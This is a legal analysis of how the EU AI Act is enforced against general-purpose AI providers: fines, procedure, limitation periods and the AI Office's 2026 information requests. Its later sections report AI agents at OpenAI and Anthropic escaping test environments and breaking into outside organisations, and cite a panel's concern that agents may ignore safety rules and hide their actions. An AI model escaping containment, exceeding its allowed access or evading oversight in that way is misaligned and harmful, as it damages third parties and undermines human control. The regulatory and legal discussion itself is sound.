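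A provider of a model with systemic risk can settle instead by offering, during a structured dialogue, to reduce that risk. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. Veldmark does not have this option, because its model carries no systemic risk and its breach concerns paperwork. It can promise to publish a summary, but the Commission cannot make the promise binding under Article 93.

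In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first find that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight (*prima facie*) and that there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Failing to publish a summary of training data would be very unlikely to qualify.

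CCIA Europe wanted this power deleted. It argued that the Act and the market surveillance regulation allow interim measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers its parent law does not contain. Uuk supported the power because harm from a faulty model can spread quickly to the products built on it. Uuk also wanted the power to remain available after proceedings open. The Commission did not change the power's scope or timing.

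The legal objection seems serious. The Commission based the regulation on two articles of the Act that let it set out arrangements for evaluations and procedural safeguards for fining proceedings. An order to keep a model off the market does not obviously fall under either. Article 101 also does not expressly list disobeying an interim order as a ground for a fine. The first provider to receive such an order would have good reason to challenge it in court.

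### Preliminary findings and the company's defence

Christoph describes requests, evaluations and measures as a sequence designed to escalate, but the Commission can fine a provider without going through every step. It may open proceedings against Veldmark over the missing summary alone.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send Veldmark its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to respond in writing. The draft had set the minimum at 14 days. CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, to match competition law. Veldmark can request an extension if it gives reasons before the deadline, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

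The response may not exceed 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each, excluding annexes that only supply evidence and are of proportionate length. That should be ample in a case about a missing summary, but it could be tight in a dispute over whether a company had properly assessed the risk of its model helping someone build a biological weapon. The Commission did not add the waiver that CCIA Europe had requested. The final regulation also does not provide for the oral hearing or independent hearing officer that BSA requested, both of which are standard in competition cases.

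Veldmark can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts working for Veldmark can normally read the unredacted file, but they may not tell the company what is in it. The Commission does not disclose its internal documents, and in exceptional cases it can also withhold other documents from the outside advisers.

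If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the case, the Commission must hear that provider first. It can reopen a case if, for example, the company's information turns out to have been misleading or earlier measures have not worked. The draft let the Commission reopen cases "at any time", and CCIA Europe wanted to allow this only when there was significant new evidence. The Commission removed "at any time" but left the list of grounds open-ended.

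### How large the fine can be

The maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a turnover of T euros:

maximum fine = the larger of 0.03 × T and €15 million

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion |

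The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum applies, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. Veldmark's maximum fine is 7.5% of its turnover, and Article 101 does not set a lower maximum for small firms.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum fine for four kinds of conduct: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access for an evaluation. It does not support the lower maximum that Christoph gives for companies that refuse to supply information or access, which is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. That figure probably comes from a different article. According to Houthoff's *AI Act*, a law firm's guide, it applies to misleading national authorities or notified bodies, the organisations that certify products.

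So Veldmark would gain nothing by refusing to provide information. If the maximum fine for refusing were lower, a company with a serious breach to hide might do better to withhold its documents and pay the smaller fine.

The Commission must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Veldmark would struggle to deny negligence if it knew its model was general-purpose, because the Commission had published the template before the model came out. It would have a better defence if it had reasonable grounds to think its model was too narrow to count as general-purpose.

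The Commission sets the amount of a fine based on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate. It must also take into account any binding commitments and any promises the provider made under a code of practice. The Act has no formula for turning these factors into a sum, so nobody can say how large the fine for a missing summary would be until the Commission has decided some cases. A small company that publishes its summary as soon as the Office asks seems unlikely to be fined near the maximum.

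Article 101 also mentions "periodic penalty payments", which normally build up for as long as a company fails to comply. Uuk noticed that neither the Act nor the draft regulation set out when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be, whereas the EU's laws on digital services and digital markets do. The final regulation still mentions them only in its rules on time limits. If Veldmark kept refusing to publish, the Commission would have no clear basis for charging it by the day.

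Veldmark can challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the EU, which has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, meaning it can cancel, reduce or increase it. Under recital 169, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, the Court can also review the Commission's other decisions under the Act, such as an order to give access to a model.

### How far back the Commission can go

The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the five years start when the breach ends. Veldmark's breach continues until the company publishes the missing summary, so if it did that in March 2027, the Commission would have until March 2032.

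Any step in the investigation, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years. A request sent in March 2030 would move Veldmark's deadline to March 2035. CCIA Europe wanted such steps only to pause the period, but the Commission kept the restart. The total cannot exceed ten years, so the latest possible deadline would be March 2037, plus any time the Commission's decision was before the Court. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and that period can also restart.

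These rules do not settle whether the Commission can fine a company for what it did between August 2025 and August 2026, when the duties applied but Article 101 did not. The limitation period is long enough to cover that year, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids penalties heavier than those that applied at the time of the offence, and no fine applied that year. The Charter argument looks stronger, at least for a breach that ended before August 2026. For example, a company that published its summary ten months late, in July 2026, would probably escape a fine.

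Veldmark could be fined either way, because its summary was still missing when the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026. The dispute affects only the amount of the fine. Veldmark could argue that the Commission should measure the duration of the breach from that date, not from the model's release in September 2025.

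## The first information requests and the dispute over escaped AI agents

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, by sending formal requests for information to providers of GPAI models. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. Two days later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

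### The requests of August 2026

The Office sent one set of questions to some developers of what Virkkunen called the "most advanced" models. It asked how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, and especially how they would stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. A company that did not receive the request may therefore have answered similar questions earlier.

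The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright. According to Euractiv, the Commission wrote to developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Failing to publish a summary can itself breach the Act. Answering the informal questions had been voluntary, so the letter required some companies to answer questions they had been free to ignore.

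Mätzler describes the letters slightly differently. He says providers of models with systemic risk received "additional questions" on their safety duties under Article 55. This suggests a single questionnaire with an extra part for the largest developers. If so, some companies may have had to answer questions on both safety and copyright.

The word "simple" may have a legal meaning. In EU competition law, a company can't be fined for ignoring a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading answer. If it doesn't reply, the Commission can adopt a decision requiring an answer. Euractiv described a similar process under the AI Act, in which the Commission sends a second request and a company risks a fine if it ignores it. Article 101 does not require a second request, so the Commission seems to have chosen to give companies another chance.

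### The break-ins and the October requests

By the time these letters went out, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had left their test environments and broken into other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

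OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, Euractiv reported. The notification does not commit OpenAI to accepting that the Act covers the incident. Signatories of the Code of Practice have only five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a company unsure of its legal position has good reason to report first and dispute the Act's coverage later. It is less clear whether Anthropic made a formal report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that both companies gave the Office documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews findings.

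A United Nations panel of 40 AI experts, separate from the EU's Scientific Panel, examined the OpenAI incident in September. The press release for its brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It also raises a more serious concern, that agents trained by today's methods may develop their own aims, deliberately ignore safety rules and hide what they are doing. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control. The AI Office can expect a company to have basic security in place, but would find it harder to blame one for a weakness in training methods that its competitors share.

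Virkkunen convened a special meeting of the EU's Scientific Panel on 9 October. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* lists the meeting's subjects as loss-of-control incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The experts told her that leading laboratories were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported, according to Euronews.

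The Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices. The Scientific Panel contributed questions after its October meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Because the Office can fine a provider for an incomplete answer, asking about every breach made it risky for either company to mention only the incidents that were already public.

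Reports differ on whether the two companies were also sent the first requests in August. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, links them to the requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, the subjects of the August letters. Virkkunen had listed those subjects in a speech in Dublin on 14 October without naming any company. Stanciuc dates the requests to both companies to October. Most likely there were two rounds, a general one in August and one in October about the incidents, and some press accounts merged them. That would fit the panel's involvement, because its members could not have contributed questions after 9 October to letters sent in August. But it does not show whether OpenAI and Anthropic also received the August letters. Virkkunen said only that those had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

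Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing" the answers. Neither company immediately responded to Bloomberg's request for comment. The Commission had announced no proceedings when Stanciuc wrote about the report on 6 December. It has not found that either company broke the Act.

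### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Some lawyers doubt that the Commission can investigate the incidents, because both companies were still testing the models and had not released them in the EU. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He added that the law's drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

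The wording of the Act supports him well. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 3(63) also excludes models in development from the definition of a GPAI model. An escape does not obviously change this. Under the Act, a company puts an AI system into service by supplying it for first use, or using it itself, for its intended purpose. Breaking into Hugging Face was presumably not the intended purpose of OpenAI's agents, and Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent had been put into service.

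Article 2(8) contains one exception, for testing in real-world conditions, but it would be hard to apply to an agent that was supposed to stay inside its test environment. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Although an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, this definition describes a planned trial.

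A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, accepted part of Scannell's argument. "We won't enforce in the testing phase," the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

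Under Article 2, the Act covers a GPAI model if its provider places it on the EU market. Damage the model does in the EU does not bring it within the Act, so the comparison, though intuitive, does not hold. The official may have been thinking of Article 3(65), which defines a systemic risk partly by its significant impact on the EU market. That definition determines which risks a provider has to assess and does not affect which activities the Act covers.

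Recital 97 may help the Commission more. It rules out duties for models used purely internally, but only if this use does not affect people's rights. A break-in that exposed customers' data could well affect those rights. But the recital concerns a company using a model in its own processes, which differs from testing one, and it cannot override an exemption in the Act's articles.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested a different argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, the breach is the provider's failure to foresee the risk and guard against it, and the break-in is only evidence of that failure.

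Article 55(1)(b) fits this argument well because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. Legislators would have had little reason to mention development if nothing that happened before release could count. Recital 114 calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle and for evaluations "in particular" before its first release. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can also arise before training begins, so legislators expected some duties to apply before release.

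Scannell's side can reply that Article 55 binds only providers of GPAI models with systemic risk, and that a model still in testing is not yet a GPAI model. One way to reconcile the provisions is to require the provider to be able to show its assessment once it releases the model. The Office would then not supervise testing, but after the release it could check whether the company had properly assessed the risk of an escape during development. A company that abandoned the model after the incident would have no obligations under Article 55 for that model.

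The Commission's 2025 guidelines offer another route, which does not depend on the escape, because they count a provider's update as the same model if it builds on the same pre-training run. Article 2(8) exempts only work done before a model reaches the market. So if OpenAI or Anthropic was testing a new version of a model it had already released in the EU, the Commission could say that the model was on the market all along and that the exemption had ended. The result depends on which pre-training run the tested version came from:

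| Pre-training run behind the tested version | Is the model already on the market? | Do the Article 55 duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New run, with no version released | No | Not yet, if the exemption covers the test |
| Run behind a model first released since 2 August 2025 | Yes | Yes, if the model has systemic risk |
| Run behind a model first released before 2 August 2025 | Yes | Only from 2 August 2027 |

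The last row is awkward for the Commission. If it argued that the tested version was only an update of an old model, the company would also get the extra time the Act allows for old models.

A court would not have to accept this reasoning, because the guidelines do not bind courts. The companies could argue that Article 2(8) was meant to protect the testing of unreleased versions, and that recital 97 allows a modified model to count as a new one. But both companies signed the Code's safety and security chapter, under which signatories commit to managing risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. They also promised always to consider the risk of losing human control. These voluntary commitments cannot widen the Act's scope, but they make it harder for either company to argue that the Office has no role in how the company contains its agents during tests.

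Timing could also limit a fine. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July 2026, before the Commission could impose fines under these rules, and a penalty for conduct that had ended by then would face the objection under the Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission would be safer relying on a failing that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment the company had still not corrected. Answers to its question about what the companies have changed since the incidents would help establish that. The Commission could also ask for corrective measures, which are not penalties.

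The argument about risk assessment seems the soundest of these, especially if the tested versions belonged to models already on the market. The official's argument about effects in the EU has the least support in the text. But the Commission does not have to settle the question before it investigates. Both companies supply models in the EU, so the Office can ask how they manage risks whether or not the Act covers a particular test. The Commission's broad interpretation could lead to its first legal battles with the companies, according to Punto Informatico.

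Even if Scannell is right, other laws still apply. Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with other EU law. However, the EU's directive on hacking covers only intentional attacks, and prosecutors would struggle to prove intent if nobody had told the agent to break in. In the United States, a non-profit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies, according to an Axios report cited by Bot Mutiny.

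### Staff and the ability to check what companies report

In mid-2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The figure came up after a question about whether the EU had enough technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models, following revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model. The Office has since gained its enforcement powers and, under the Digital Omnibus, a larger share of the supervision of AI systems.

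Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, has called for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. That would be four times the Office's 40 safety staff, if they are the right comparison. But it is hard to tell from a headcount whether the Office has people who could test an advanced model or find a gap in a company's account of an incident. AI companies compete with the Office for these specialists.

An open letter in November 2026 warned that the strictest duties depend on providers' own declarations. The Commission can impose those duties on a model that its provider has not declared, but it first has to find out that the model qualifies. That should be manageable for a well-known chatbot, whose abilities anyone can compare with its rivals', but much harder for a model that a company uses only in-house.

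The Office faces the same difficulty with the October requests, in which it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for all instances of a model breaching containment. An organisation that an agent attacks may notice and report the attack, but an escape that harms nobody outside the company may leave traces only in the company's logs. The threat of a fine for a misleading answer should discourage a company from hiding incidents it knows about, but it cannot make the company report incidents it has missed.

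The Commission says it is ready. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen, in her reply on staffing, said that from August 2026 providers would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission department that includes the Office, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to Mythos. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support the testing of models. Mätzler, who saw the August requests from the providers' side, thinks it "has done its homework".

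Compulsory access helps only if the Office has people who know what to look for. It can bring in outside experts, and it has been working out how to use them. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the Office held on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators need. The Commission's *Call for participants* sought experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. The term suggests evaluators who work inside a company, where they could compare its answers with its records.

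The Scientific Panel adds expertise that the Office would struggle to hire, but its members, mostly academics, started only in June 2026. They first met in person on 23 November, when the Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions. According to the European Commission, they spent the afternoon deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations, loss of control and other risks. The meeting took place less than two weeks before Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could be imminent.
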